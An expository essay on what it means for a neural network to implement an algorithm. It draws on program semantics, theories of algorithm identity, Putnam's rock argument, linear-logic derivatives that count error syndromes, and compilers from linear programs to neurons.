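# Formal Semantics of Programs and the Algorithm a Neural Network Implements

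## Function, program and algorithm

Formal semantics is the branch of computer science that gives programs mathematical meanings, so that people can prove what a program does without running it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. The two fields meet in the claim that a network "implements" an algorithm, such as a method for adding numbers or for telling whether two objects match. Interpretability researchers make this claim but have no agreed definition of what makes it true. One candidate definition starts from linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, and ends up defining implementation by the shape of the function that training minimises. Another, causal abstraction, requires that changes inside the network have the same effects as matching changes to a simple model. A third identifies the algorithm with a circuit, a subset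 of the network's components that carries out the behaviour.

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, often max(0, n), which replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. Training begins with random weights. A program then changes them in many small steps, each of which tends to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. In the simplest case, the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so training does not directly constrain how the network computes a right answer.

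Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input and read or overwrite any activation. The function it computes, meaning the pairing of inputs with outputs, is therefore known exactly, but there is no written description of its algorithm, meaning how the network gets from input to output.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to check by hand, with four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Each input here is 0 or 1. In the first layer, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 exactly when x₁ and x₂ match. Another pair of units does the same for x₃ and x₄. The remaining weights make the output 0 when the two comparisons agree and positive when they disagree. The natural reading is that the network compares the first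 two inputs, compares the last two, and then compares the results. The output is also 0 exactly when the number of ones is even, however, and one could determine that by counting the ones or by pairing x₁ with x₃ instead. The weights seem to favour the first reading, but it is much less obvious what makes that reading right, and a trained network with billions of weights rarely has such tidy pairs of units.

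### One function, two algorithms

A program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop or a formula. The loop starts with a total of 0 and adds each number in turn. For n = 10, the total runs through 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same result, 10 × 11 / 2 = 55. The two procedures agree for every positive whole number, so they compute the same function on those inputs.

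They differ in nearly everything else. The loop needs more additions as n grows, while the formula always takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. If someone changes the loop's total from 10 to 11 after the fourth step, the answer becomes 56. The formula has no running total to change. Their answers can also differ on inputs that neither was written for. When n = −3, a loop that counts up from 1 to n never starts and returns 0, whereas the formula returns 3. Someone who knew the algorithms could predict these results, but someone who had only seen their outputs for positive numbers could not.

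### What a program means

Denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical object, its denotation, built from the denotations of the program's parts. In the classical version this object is a function, so a loop and a formula that compute the same function have the same denotation. Girard, Taylor and Lafont object to this in *Proofs and Types* (1989), in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Sense, Denotation and Semantics*. They accept that 27 × 37 and 999 denote the same integer, but say that this "misses the essential point" that finding this out takes a finite computation. If the two expressions were the same in every respect, nobody would bother to state that they are equal. In 1892 the philosopher Gottlob Frege had distinguished what an expression denotes from its sense, the way it presents what it denotes. The mathematician Daniel Murfet applies this distinction to computing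 in his slides *What is computation?* (2014), where 2 × 2 and 4 have the same denotation but different senses, and the sense is the algorithm.

Mathematics once had a notion of function closer to sense. According to Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, the modern view of a function as a set of input-output pairs displaced an older view of a function as a rule, which nobody ever made precise enough to compete. Abramsky's example shows how little of the rule survives in classical denotational semantics. A program can compute "A or B" left-first, by evaluating A and turning to B only if A is false, or right-first, by starting with B. The two programs agree on all four combinations of true and false, and differ only when one input never returns a value. If A is true and B runs forever, the left-first program returns "true" and the right-first program hangs. Denotational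 semantics has a special value for "never returns", so it can distinguish these two programs, but only because one hangs where the other doesn't. The loop and the formula for the sum always return on positive inputs, so denotational semantics cannot distinguish them there.

The classical model is also too fine in places, giving different meanings to some pairs of programs that no test within the language can distinguish. This happens because the model contains a "parallel or", a function that returns "true" as soon as either input does, even if the other runs forever. No program in an ordinary sequential language can define this function, because the program would have to evaluate one input first.

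Operational semantics, at the other extreme, gives rules for single steps of execution and defines a program's meaning as the run those rules produce. This rightly distinguishes the loop from the formula. It also distinguishes a loop that counts up from one that counts down, and a program from a copy with one idle step added, unless someone decides which differences to ignore. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) makes one such decision by defining an algorithm as a set of execution traces. Under that definition, two differently written programs for the identity function on truth values express the same algorithm. This result is sensible, but it depends on what one chooses to record in a trace.

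What Abramsky (2013), in *Semantics of Interaction*, calls intensional semantics lies between the two. It is meant to keep the mathematical structure of denotations and add time. Game semantics is the best-developed version. It treats a run as a dialogue between a program and its environment. The environment moves first, the two alternate, and the meaning of the program is a strategy, a rule that determines the program's next move from the dialogue so far. For a single truth value, the environment requests the value and the program replies "true" or "false", or never replies. A program that computes a function also requests its inputs. Left-first "or" requests A first, while right-first "or" requests B first. Their strategies differ at the program's first move, so we can distinguish them without using an input that hangs.

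Game semantics also hides some of what happens inside a system. It joins two programs by playing their strategies against each other and then deleting the moves that passed between them, which leaves only the exchange with the outside world. If the loop and the formula each read n once, both reduce to the same strategy, which requests n and replies with the sum. *Dynamic Game Semantics* (Yamada and Abramsky, 2016) makes the deletion a separate operation that matches the single steps of the operational semantics, and so distinguishes programs that have the same value but different algorithms.

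The geometry of interaction, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the late 1980s, studies the running process itself. Programs are proofs in linear logic, and running a program means removing the detours from a proof until none is left. Girard represents the proof as an operator, roughly a matrix that may be infinite, and the run as a formula in such operators. Murfet has the same aim but uses different mathematics. In the slides, the meaning of the finished proof for 4 is an object X. The unfinished proof, which joins a doubling program to the input 2, has as its meaning a larger object made up of X and a shifted copy of X, together with two operators that single out X inside it. So 2 × 2 and 4 have different meanings, and a computable procedure leads from the first to the second.

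These theories differ on which programs are the same because their makers designed them for different purposes. *Distributed Games and Strategies* (2016) contrasts semanticists, who look for equivalences that hold in a very broad range of contexts, with algorithm designers, who want the best method for one narrow task. It also says that over-abstraction has largely cut traditional denotational semantics off from algorithmic concerns.

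### When are two algorithms the same?

At a panel on the future of logic, published in 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would settle when two programs express the same one, a problem he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". *What Is an Algorithm?* (Moschovakis, 2000) had already offered a candidate definition. The usual practice is to identify an algorithm with an abstract machine, which consists of a set of states, a rule for moving between them, and a way to read off the output. Moschovakis argues that this fails for mergesort, the method that splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Two equations define mergesort. The first defines sort(u) as u itself if u has at most one element, and otherwise as merge(sort(first half), sort(second half)). The second defines merge, also in terms of itself.

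Mergesort is hard to identify with any one machine, because different compilers can turn its equations into different machines. One sorts the left half first, another sorts the right half first, and a third sorts both at once. These machines seem equivalent, but it is hard to say in what sense without saying that they all implement mergesort, which is what we need to define. The textbook proof that mergesort needs at most |u| log₂|u| comparisons for a list of length |u| uses only the equations, not a machine.

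Moschovakis concludes that the algorithm is the system of equations, taken as a mathematical object rather than as text. This object is a recursor, a tuple (α₀, α₁, …, αₖ). The parts α₁ to αₖ are the right-hand sides of equations dᵢ = αᵢ(x, d₁, …, dₖ) for the unknowns d₁ to dₖ, which may themselves be functions, and α₀ computes the output from the solution. Solving the system means starting with unknowns that are defined nowhere and applying the equations repeatedly. The first round defines sort on lists of length 0 and 1, later rounds define it on longer lists, and the limit is the least solution. Machines are only implementations of the algorithm, and their steps must contain the recursor's abstract computation. Two recursors model the same algorithm if reordering the equations and relabelling the values of the unknowns can turn one into the other. Moschovakis and Paschalis, in *Elementary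 algorithms and their implementations*, compare the project to the definition of real numbers as cuts in the rationals, which gave analysis a foundation without specifying how to write a number down.

This test separates the loop from the formula, but it also separates many other pairs of programs. Suppose a program needs the value γ(x) in two places. A version that computes it twice is not isomorphic to one that computes it once and reuses the result, and Moschovakis accepts that the second is therefore a different algorithm, an optimisation of the first. He also concedes that the relation is "very fine" and that a useful theory would need coarser ones, which he leaves as an open problem. Gurevich and Andreas Blass disputed the claim about machines in their 2002 paper *Algorithms vs. Machines*, which uses a state machine to describe mergesort at its natural level of abstraction, though that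 machine is itself recursive.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, take Shore's pessimism further and argue that no equivalence relation captures the notion of sameness for algorithms. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, which divides 6, so the method stops. Euclid's own version subtracts, so 21 becomes 15, then 9, then 3, and then 6 becomes 3, which makes the two numbers equal. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who cannot yet divide can carry it out, so there is a case for calling the two versions different algorithms. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm". They also use that name for a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple, which can change every intermediate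 value.

Blass and colleagues show that translating the two versions of Euclid's algorithm into programs for a standard low-level machine makes it harder to decide whether they are the same algorithm, because the answer then depends on how numbers are written, which has nothing to do with Euclid. On a Turing machine that writes numbers in unary, as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. If the machine first converts the numbers to decimal and uses long division, the two programs differ.

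Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose two programs each run in linear time and need very little memory, and the output of one is fed into the other. Storing the whole intermediate result keeps the time linear but takes a lot of memory. Recomputing each character when it is needed saves the memory but makes the running time quadratic. An engineer with a tight memory limit would consider these different algorithms, while someone with a large computer and a short input would consider the difference an implementation detail.

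Even a single judge with a single purpose has trouble defining when two algorithms are the same, because an equivalence relation has to be transitive: if A is the same as B and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the stack into piles of about s papers, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles. With s = 1 this is mergesort. Once s is more than half the number of papers, there is only one pile, and this is insertion sort. Nobody would say that moving from piles of four to piles of five changes the algorithm, yet, as in the paradox of the heap, enough such small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

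I think the argument about transitivity is the least damaging of these, because a precise working definition can be a useful substitute for a vague concept, and mathematicians adopt such definitions constantly.

The points about notation and purpose are more serious. They rule out a single relation that works for all uses, but still allow one that fits a stated use.

Another option is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a distance, which Blass and colleagues had noted was missing. Doubrovinski (2025) defines one in *A metric on programs computing the same function*. It uses transformations that rewrite programs without ever changing the function they compute, and measures each transformation by the length of its shortest description. The distance between two programs is the smallest limit on this length that still allows a chain of transformations to lead from one program to the other.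 Doubrovinski proves that every function has pairs of programs that are arbitrarily far apart. But two short programs for the same function, such as the loop and the formula, are always close, because a transformation that only swaps one text for the other is also short. Worse for practical use, when the function has infinitely many inputs, no procedure can even roughly estimate the distance in general.

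### Putnam's rock

To say which algorithm a neural network implements, we must decide which of its many internal states stand for which steps, as well as which programs count as the same. A program text already lists its steps, but a network does not. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that without strict rules for matching states to steps, the answer is worthless, because every ordinary physical system would implement every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and fixed transitions between them).

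*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument that a rock implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so each of the seven minutes corresponds to its own region of states, s₁ to s₇. An automaton that alternates between A and B can be mapped onto these regions. If A stands for "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

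Chalmers replies that the mapping matches only one run of the automaton. To implement an automaton, a system must be such that if it were in a state that stands for A, however it got there, it would go on to a state that stands for B. This must also hold for states that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07. Mark Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes this appeal to what would have happened. Chalmers himself shows that the stronger condition is not enough, since a rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where one sets it meets the condition for every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a memory that records all its inputs, it implements the second, because each history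 of inputs now has its own physical state, which can be mapped to whatever state the prime-tester would be in.

Chalmers argues that the problem arises because the states of these automata have no parts. He introduces combinatorial state automata, whose state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. A rule for each component gives its next value from the old values of the components and the input. An implementation must put each component in a separate physical region, and the transitions must be correct for every combination of component values, including combinations that no actual run produces. A separate input memory in each region is no longer enough, because one region's record does not include the contents of the others. The trick still works only if every region copies the contents of all the regions at every step. With three components, that makes the system about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times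 larger after 100 steps.

Chalmers admits that the absurdly growing system still formally passes the test. He thinks a further condition on its causal structure should exclude it, but he does not formulate one. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place.

The second gap matters in practice for neural networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Experimenters could not match the variables of the three-step comparison procedure to separate groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a direction spread over many units. Some recoding must therefore be legitimate. But Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues,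 which shows that, under minimal assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if any reversible recoding is allowed. This is Putnam's conclusion again, even with the conditions about interventions in force.

### Five requirements

If Blass and colleagues are right that two algorithms can count as the same for one purpose and not for another, a definition of "the algorithm a network implements" has to start from what people want it for. Mostly they want to predict what a network will do in situations that nobody has tested. Geiger and colleagues also tie the question of implementation to generalisation and prediction. A definition that serves this purpose should meet five requirements.

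1. It separates algorithms that share a function, because otherwise the claim adds nothing to a table of inputs and outputs.
2. It excludes arbitrary algorithms, because a relation that holds between every network and every algorithm gives no information about any of them.
3. It does not hang on arbitrary encoding choices, because the two versions of Euclid's method should not merge or separate according to how a machine writes its numbers.
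4. It can be measured on a trained network, because a definition that no procedure can check, even approximately, cannot support a claim about an actual model.
5. It predicts behaviour on new inputs, because two algorithms can agree on every tested case and still part at the first untested one, as the loop and the formula do at −3.

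## Linear logic and the derivative of a program

One way to distinguish two programs that compute the same function is to count how often each uses its input and work out what happens when a single use goes wrong. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, provides a way to count the uses. The derivative that Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier defined for programs in 2003 describes the effect of changing one use. Daniel Murfet and several co-authors have combined the two in a theory where programs with identical outputs can respond differently to errors.

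### Counting uses

In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times. From A and "A implies B" one can conclude B and still use A again. In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. The linear implication A ⊸ B stands for a way of turning one A into one B, and applying it consumes the A. If A is a coin and A ⊸ B is a machine that turns a coin into a cup of coffee, a proof can use them to get the coffee, but it can't end with both the coffee and the coin.

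Some assumptions should be reusable, such as data that a program keeps in memory. Girard marks these with an exclamation mark, so a proof may use !A any number of times, including zero. The usual "A implies B" then becomes !A ⊸ B.

*Logic and linear algebra* (Murfet, 2014) sets out the four rules for the mark !. Contraction copies an assumption !A so that a proof can use it in two places. Weakening lets a proof carry an assumption !A without using it. Dereliction takes a single A out of !A, and the proof then consumes it. Promotion makes a conclusion reusable if its proof rests only on reusable assumptions.

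### Running a proof

Logicians write A ⊢ B for "B follows from A". A proof of A ⊢ B can also serve as a program with inputs of type A and outputs of type B. To run it on an input, which is a proof of A, one joins the two proofs with the cut rule, the formal version of citing a lemma. A set of rewriting rules called cut-elimination then removes the cut step by step. Girard proved that every proof in linear logic can be rewritten this way into one without cuts, and the cut-free proof is the program's output.

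Murfet's running example is the Church numeral 2, a program that takes a function f and applies it twice, so that x becomes f(f(x)). In linear logic, the proof starts with one x of type A and two functions, f₁ and f₂, each of type A ⊸ A, and applies them in turn to get f₂(f₁(x)). Leaving x to be supplied later gives a proof that takes f₁ and f₂ and returns a function of type A ⊸ A. Two derelictions then allow f₁ and f₂ to come from reusable sources, and a contraction lets a single reusable f supply both. The result is a proof of !(A ⊸ A) ⊢ A ⊸ A with one dereliction for each use of f.

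To run this proof on a function π, we make π reusable by promotion and join it to the numeral with a cut. Cut-elimination then copies π at the contraction and opens one copy at each dereliction, which leaves π followed by π.

A semantics of linear logic has to give a proof the same meaning before and after cut-elimination. A program joined to its input therefore means the same as its output, just as 2 × 2 means the same as 4 in the classical theory. But two programs without an input can have different meanings even if they return the same output for every input, and the derivative depends on this.

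### Programs as linear maps

The Sweedler semantics, named after the algebraist Moss Sweedler, gives each type a vector space and each proof a linear map, which is a map that respects addition and scaling. But most programs are not linear in their inputs. For example, a program that takes a function f and applies it twice is not linear in f. If f multiplies by 3, the result multiplies by 9. If f is doubled to multiply by 6, the result multiplies by 36, which is four times as much, but a linear program would only double it.

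The semantics handles this by giving !A a much larger space than A. For every vector P, the larger space contains a separate element ⟨P⟩, the reusable version of P, and ⟨P⟩ + ⟨Q⟩ is not the same as ⟨P + Q⟩. It also contains an element ⟨P; v⟩ for each direction v away from P, and further elements for several directions at once. The rules for the reusable mark become linear maps on this space. In the table, u ⊗ v stands for a pair of vectors, one for each copy.

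| Element | Use it | Copy it | Discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨P⟩ | P | ⟨P⟩ ⊗ ⟨P⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨P; v⟩ | v | ⟨P; v⟩ ⊗ ⟨P⟩ + ⟨P⟩ ⊗ ⟨P; v⟩ | 0 |

The Church numeral 2 copies its input ⟨f⟩ to get ⟨f⟩ ⊗ ⟨f⟩, uses both copies to get f ⊗ f, and composes them to get f∘f, the function that applies f twice. The only non-linear step is the earlier one, from f to ⟨f⟩.

The same map also accepts ⟨f; g⟩. Copying gives a sum of two terms, one with g in the first copy and one with g in the second. Using and composing the copies then gives g∘f + f∘g.

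### The derivative

This sum is the Ehrhard–Regnier derivative of "apply f twice", taken at f in the direction g. In general, the derivative of a program at an input P in the direction v is what the program's linear map returns for ⟨P; v⟩. It is the sum of the results obtained by replacing each use of P with v, one use at a time.

For numbers, this derivative agrees with school calculus. If f is multiplication by 3 and g is multiplication by 5, then g∘f + f∘g is multiplication by 15 + 15 = 30, which equals the derivative of x² at 3, times 5. Clift and Murfet (2019), in *Cofree coalgebras and differential linear logic*, prove that the usual rules of differentiation hold throughout the Sweedler semantics. The derivative of a constant is zero, the derivative of a linear map is constant, and the product and chain rules apply. The semantics is therefore a model of differential linear logic, which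 adds rules for taking derivatives to linear logic.

The definition also applies to programs that don't operate on numbers. Clift and Murfet give the example of a program that repeats a binary sequence, turning S into SS. Its derivative at S in the direction T is ST + TS. With S = 01 and T = 11, this is 0111 + 1101, where the plus sign is a formal sum that keeps both sequences instead of adding them as numbers. Informally, one can find the derivative by multiplying out (S + εT)(S + εT) for a tiny ε and taking the terms that contain ε once.

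The derivative is easiest to describe for what Murfet and his co-authors call plain proofs. A proof is plain if cut-elimination can transform it into a form that makes a fixed number of copies of each input, whatever the inputs are, and then passes them to a linear part that uses every copy once. The Church numeral 2 is plain, with two copies of f. Multiplication of two Church numerals is not plain, because it repeats one input a number of times given by the other.

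Suppose a plain proof uses its single input n times and has the linear part π. Its derivative at P in the direction v is

π(v, P, …, P) + π(P, v, P, …, P) + … + π(P, …, P, v),

with n terms, one for each use. If the proof never uses its input, the sum is empty and the derivative is zero.

Ehrhard and Regnier interpret such sums as a non-deterministic choice of which occurrence of P to replace. Clift and Murfet (2019), in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*, point out that this explains which outputs can occur but not how many times each one occurs in the sum, and they set out to find what those numbers count.

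### Errors that differ from one read to the next

The definition starts from the way scientists propagate errors in measurements. If a quantity depends smoothly on several measurements and only one of them is uncertain, the size of the derivative with respect to that measurement is roughly the uncertainty in the result divided by the uncertainty in the measurement. Although a bit can't change by a small amount, the probability that it is wrong can, so one can define the derivative of a discrete program as the output's probability of error divided by the input's, in the limit where both are small.

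This requires a rule for carrying uncertainty through a program. The standard rule is to draw the input once from its probability distribution and then run the program on that input. Clift and Murfet reject this rule for this purpose because the outcome depends only on the function the program computes, so two programs that compute the same function would always have the same derivative.

In the Sweedler semantics, evaluating a program at ⟨P⟩ when P is a mixture of inputs gives a different rule, under which the program draws an independent sample each time it uses the input. Clift and Murfet call the resulting output probabilities "naive probability", and they prove that for plain proofs the Ehrhard–Regnier derivative is the rate at which these probabilities change.

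*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) turns this into a count using error syndromes, a term borrowed from the theory of error-correcting codes. An error syndrome records, for each read of each input in one run, whether the read was correct and, if not, which wrong value it gave. A bit that a program reads n times has 2ⁿ error syndromes, of which n contain a single error.

Suppose the correct input is 0 and each read independently gives 1 with probability w. A particular syndrome with one error has probability w(1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹, which is close to w when w is small. Any syndrome with two or more errors has probability of order w² or less, so it adds nothing to the slope of the output's error probability at w = 0. That slope is therefore the number of single-error syndromes that change the output. Murfet and Troiani prove this for the derivative of a plain proof and also track which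 wrong output each syndrome produces. If three single-error syndromes produce output τ, the derivative contains the difference between τ and the correct output, with coefficient 3.

### Always zero, in three ways

The following programs take one bit x and should always return 0:

- "Always output 0" ignores x.
- "x XOR x" reads x twice and returns 1 if the two reads differ.
- "If x then 0 else x" reads x once to choose a branch, and reads it again if the first read was 0.

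They compute the same function, so no test on reliable inputs can distinguish them. Now suppose the correct value is 0 and each read gives 1 with probability w. The two programs that use x have four error syndromes.

| First read | Second read | Probability | At w = 0.1 | x XOR x | If x then 0 else x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − w)² | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | w(1 − w) | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
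| 1 | 0 | w(1 − w) | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | w² | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

XOR returns a wrong answer in the two middle rows, so its error probability is 2w(1 − w), or 0.18 at w = 0.1. When both reads are wrong, they have the same value and the errors cancel. The slope of the error probability is 2 − 4w. At w = 0 it equals 2, the number of single-error syndromes that change the output.

The conditional program fails only if the first read is right and the second is wrong. Its error probability is w(1 − w), or 0.09 at w = 0.1, and its slope at w = 0 is 1. If the correct input is 1 instead, the slope is still 1, but the error comes from a wrong first read. A false 0 sends the program into the second branch, where it reads the true 1 and returns it. "Always output 0" makes no reads, so its error probability and slope are 0. The three programs have slopes of 0, 1 and 2.

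The differences disappear under the standard rule, where the program draws x once, gets 1 with probability w, and copies the result. The two copies are always equal, so XOR and the conditional program both return 0. All three programs therefore have an error probability of 0 for every w.

The two rules correspond to different elements of the space for reusable inputs. The vectors e₀ and e₁ represent the two bits. Drawing once corresponds to (1 − w)⟨e₀⟩ + w⟨e₁⟩, which the copying map turns into (1 − w)⟨e₀⟩ ⊗ ⟨e₀⟩ + w⟨e₁⟩ ⊗ ⟨e₁⟩, so the copies always match. Drawing at every use corresponds to ⟨(1 − w)e₀ + we₁⟩, and copying this gives two independent mixtures. The middle rows of the table occur only in the second case.

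Different programs can have the same slopes. For example, one program can read x three times and return the majority value, while another does the same with five reads. No single error changes either answer, so both slopes are 0, but the second derivatives differ. With three reads, the error probability is 3w² − 2w³, whose second derivative at w = 0 is 6, because three pairs of errors change the answer and each contributes 2. With five reads, it takes three errors to change the answer, so the second derivative is 0. Murfet and Troiani give a general formula for derivatives of every order in terms of counts of syndromes with the corresponding numbers of errors.

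### Is this a reasonable kind of uncertainty?

When a faulty memory cell holds a wrong bit, every read usually returns that same bit. Similarly, every unit in a neural network that takes input from the same activation receives the same number. The theory instead assumes fresh errors at each read, because they reveal how a program uses its data.

Clift and Murfet also give the rule a Bayesian reading, in which an observer watches a program run and holds a separate belief about each quantity in it. The observer treats quantities as independent even when they come from the same source. For XOR, this observer is 90% sure that each copy of x is 0 but ignores the fact that the copies must agree. Accounting for all such connections would mean tracking the joint probability of everything in the machine, which takes far more computation. Naive Bayes spam filters use the same kind of independence assumption,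 which explains the name "naive probability".

The count of harmful single errors is well defined whether or not anyone should hold the naive observer's beliefs, so the derivative doesn't depend on those beliefs being probabilities. One could object that they aren't, because they break the rules of what the physicist Richard Cox showed to be essentially the only consistent way to reason with degrees of belief. Clift and Murfet reply, perhaps rightly, that Cox's argument assumes that propositions obey ordinary Boolean logic, which the linear setting implicitly replaces.

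### Which programs the derivative separates

The formula for a plain proof depends on how many times the proof reads each input and which output the linear part returns for each combination of reads, but not on how the linear part arrives at that output. This makes the derivative coarser than some of the older theories.

Game semantics distinguishes the left-first and right-first versions of "A or B" by their first moves. If each version reads A once and B once, and A and B are independently true with probabilities a and b, both versions return "true" with probability a + b − ab. The order of evaluation therefore doesn't affect any of the derivatives.

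Storing an intermediate result makes no difference either, although Moschovakis counts it as a change of algorithm. In linear logic, making a result γ(x) reusable and then copying it means the same as copying x and computing γ twice, because cut-elimination rewrites one into the other. The sampling rule must therefore take a fresh sample of the stored result for each use, which in turn requires fresh samples of x. In an example from Clift and Murfet, one program uses its input twice and passes its result to a second program, which uses that result twice, so a single run samples the original input four times.

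If a program reads an input that doesn't affect its output, the program's derivative doesn't show that the input was read. Chalmers's prime-tester always outputs 0, so its derivative is zero and errors in its input can't reveal the test.

Murfet and Troiani get around this by applying the theory to a machine that simulates another machine by reading its code, and letting the errors occur in that code. The reads then include every instruction that the simulated machine looks up, so the syndromes give much more information about how that machine works. This approach leads to noisy Turing machines and a loss function whose minima include ordinary Turing machines.

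The count also depends on how one defines a read. Murfet and Troiani say their construction doesn't really need linear logic, since one could list the paths from each input to the output by hand and count errors along them. They prefer linear logic because it generates the paths from the program, whereas a hand-made list wouldn't explain where they came from. But a program can have several encodings in linear logic, and these could in principle give different derivatives. Clift and Murfet compare two encodings of a single Turing machine step and find that both carry probabilities forward in the same way, but Murfet and Troiani don't claim that this holds in general or that their construction is the only natural one. So the theory meets the first requirement for many pairs of programs, while the requirement about arbitrary encodings remains open.

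### Proofs that are not plain

The link between derivatives and error counts requires the number of reads to be fixed in advance. Many programs instead repeat a step until some condition holds, or a number of times set by an input. As of September 2026, Murfet and Troiani write that nobody knows whether probabilities still propagate properly through proofs that are not plain. Ehrhard and Regnier's derivative exists for such programs, but there is no guarantee that evaluating the program at a mixture of inputs gives a probability distribution over outputs, so the derivative cannot be assumed to be a rate of error.

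Limiting the running time avoids the problem in some important cases. A Turing machine may run forever, but "run this machine for t steps" has a plain encoding for each fixed t, because it can look up each part of its input only a fixed number of times.

In 2021, Ehrhard introduced another approach, coherent differentiation. Differential linear logic allows any two proofs of the same type to be added. This is awkward for a language whose programs should return one answer, and also for probabilities, because the sum of two certain outcomes has a total of 2. Coherent differentiation allows a sum only when the terms are compatible, for instance when their probabilities add up to at most 1. Deterministic and probabilistic languages can then have derivatives without treating arbitrary sums as programs. Coherent differentiation addresses a different difficulty from the one Murfet and Troiani describe.

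### Compiling linear programs to neurons

A layer of a neural network also computes a linear map before it applies its non-linear function. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to write part of a network as a program. Its language, Cajal, has truth values, conditionals and functions, and a type system that requires a program to use each variable exactly once. Both branches of a conditional may mention the same variable, since only one of them runs. Cajal has no reusable mark, so neither "x XOR x" nor "if x then false else x" is a legal program, but "if x then false else false" is.

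The compiler turns "true" into the vector (1, 0) and "false" into (0, 1). A function becomes a matrix whose columns are its outputs for these two vectors. The identity function becomes the identity matrix, and negation becomes the matrix that swaps the two entries. The two values need separate dimensions. If "true" were the number 2 and "false" the number 5, a function that always returns "true" would have to multiply 2 and 5 by the same number and get 2 both times, which is impossible.

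If a network simply picks one branch of a conditional, training gets no information about how to improve the condition, because a small change in the condition almost never changes the output. Cajal instead runs both branches and mixes the results. If the condition is the vector (α₁, α₂), the output is α₁ times the first branch plus α₂ times the second. This is an ordinary conditional when the condition is definitely "true" or "false", and in between it has a slope that training can use. Sampling once and sampling at each use do not conflict here, since nothing is used twice.

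Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiler is correct, meaning that if a complete program returns a truth value, its neurons produce the vector for that value. The key lemma shows that a program that uses a variable once compiles to something linear in that variable.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues then tested whether compiled parts help a network learn. In one task, the network had to return a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. They programmed the conditional and a fixed path that copied the image, and left the network to learn how to recognise a 1 and how to draw one. They compared it with an ordinary three-layer network. Both trained on 60,000 pairs of images, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size and five random starts for each. The ordinary network learned to output the same 1 for every input. The network with the compiled conditional learned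 to return the original when it was a 1, and at its best settings it consistently beat the ordinary network at its best. They accept that some ordinary network could probably learn the task too.

Knowing part of the algorithm also helped them find a bug. The compiled network failed on an image of a 1 that looked rather like a 2. They knew in advance which neurons held the condition, so they could check its value, and they found that the network had classified the image as "not a 1". When they overwrote that value, the network returned the original image, as it should have. They then added a penalty for misclassification to the training, and the error went away.

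The sequel, *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025), adds repetition. It represents the number n as a sequence with a 1 in position n and zeros elsewhere, and compiles "do this n times" to neurons that feed their output back into themselves. The paper also proves this compiler correct. In the test task, a network had to read a digit n and blur its image n times. The network with compiled repetition learned to do this, while a standard image network applied a more uniform blur across digits.

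It is less clear that the compiled program's correctness explains the benefit. Both papers include a control that keeps the sizes and connections of the compiled part but fills it with random, trainable weights. In a task from the first paper, deciding whether two digits are both even or both odd, the control did slightly worse than the correctly compiled networks but better than the ordinary one. In the blurring task, the control learned about as well as the correct version and was more stable early on. Much of the gain may therefore come from the sizes and connections, and less from the exact program.

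### From a network back to a program

Cajal shows precisely how certain neurons can carry out a program, but its compiler can't be run backwards to read programs out of trained networks, because many programs compile to the same neurons. The correctness proof requires a program and the value it returns to have the same vector. For example, "apply the identity function to true" and "true" both become (1, 0), so the vector doesn't record whether a function ran.

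Compiling a function also discards its steps. A program that negates a truth value twice compiles to the swapping matrix multiplied by itself, which is the identity matrix, the same matrix that a program that does nothing compiles to. For a function from truth values to truth values, the compiled matrix is its truth table. Someone who found this matrix inside a network would know which function it computes but not which program, if any, it came from.

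A trained network's weights did not come from the compiler, and its intermediate values need not resemble (1, 0) or (0, 1). Velez-Ginorio and colleagues note that non-linear neurons might produce values like (1.3, 4.7), which their theorem doesn't cover. The compiler also relies on linearity to calculate its matrices, because two outputs determine everything a linear map does to a truth value. A non-linear network can't be determined from such a short list of outputs.

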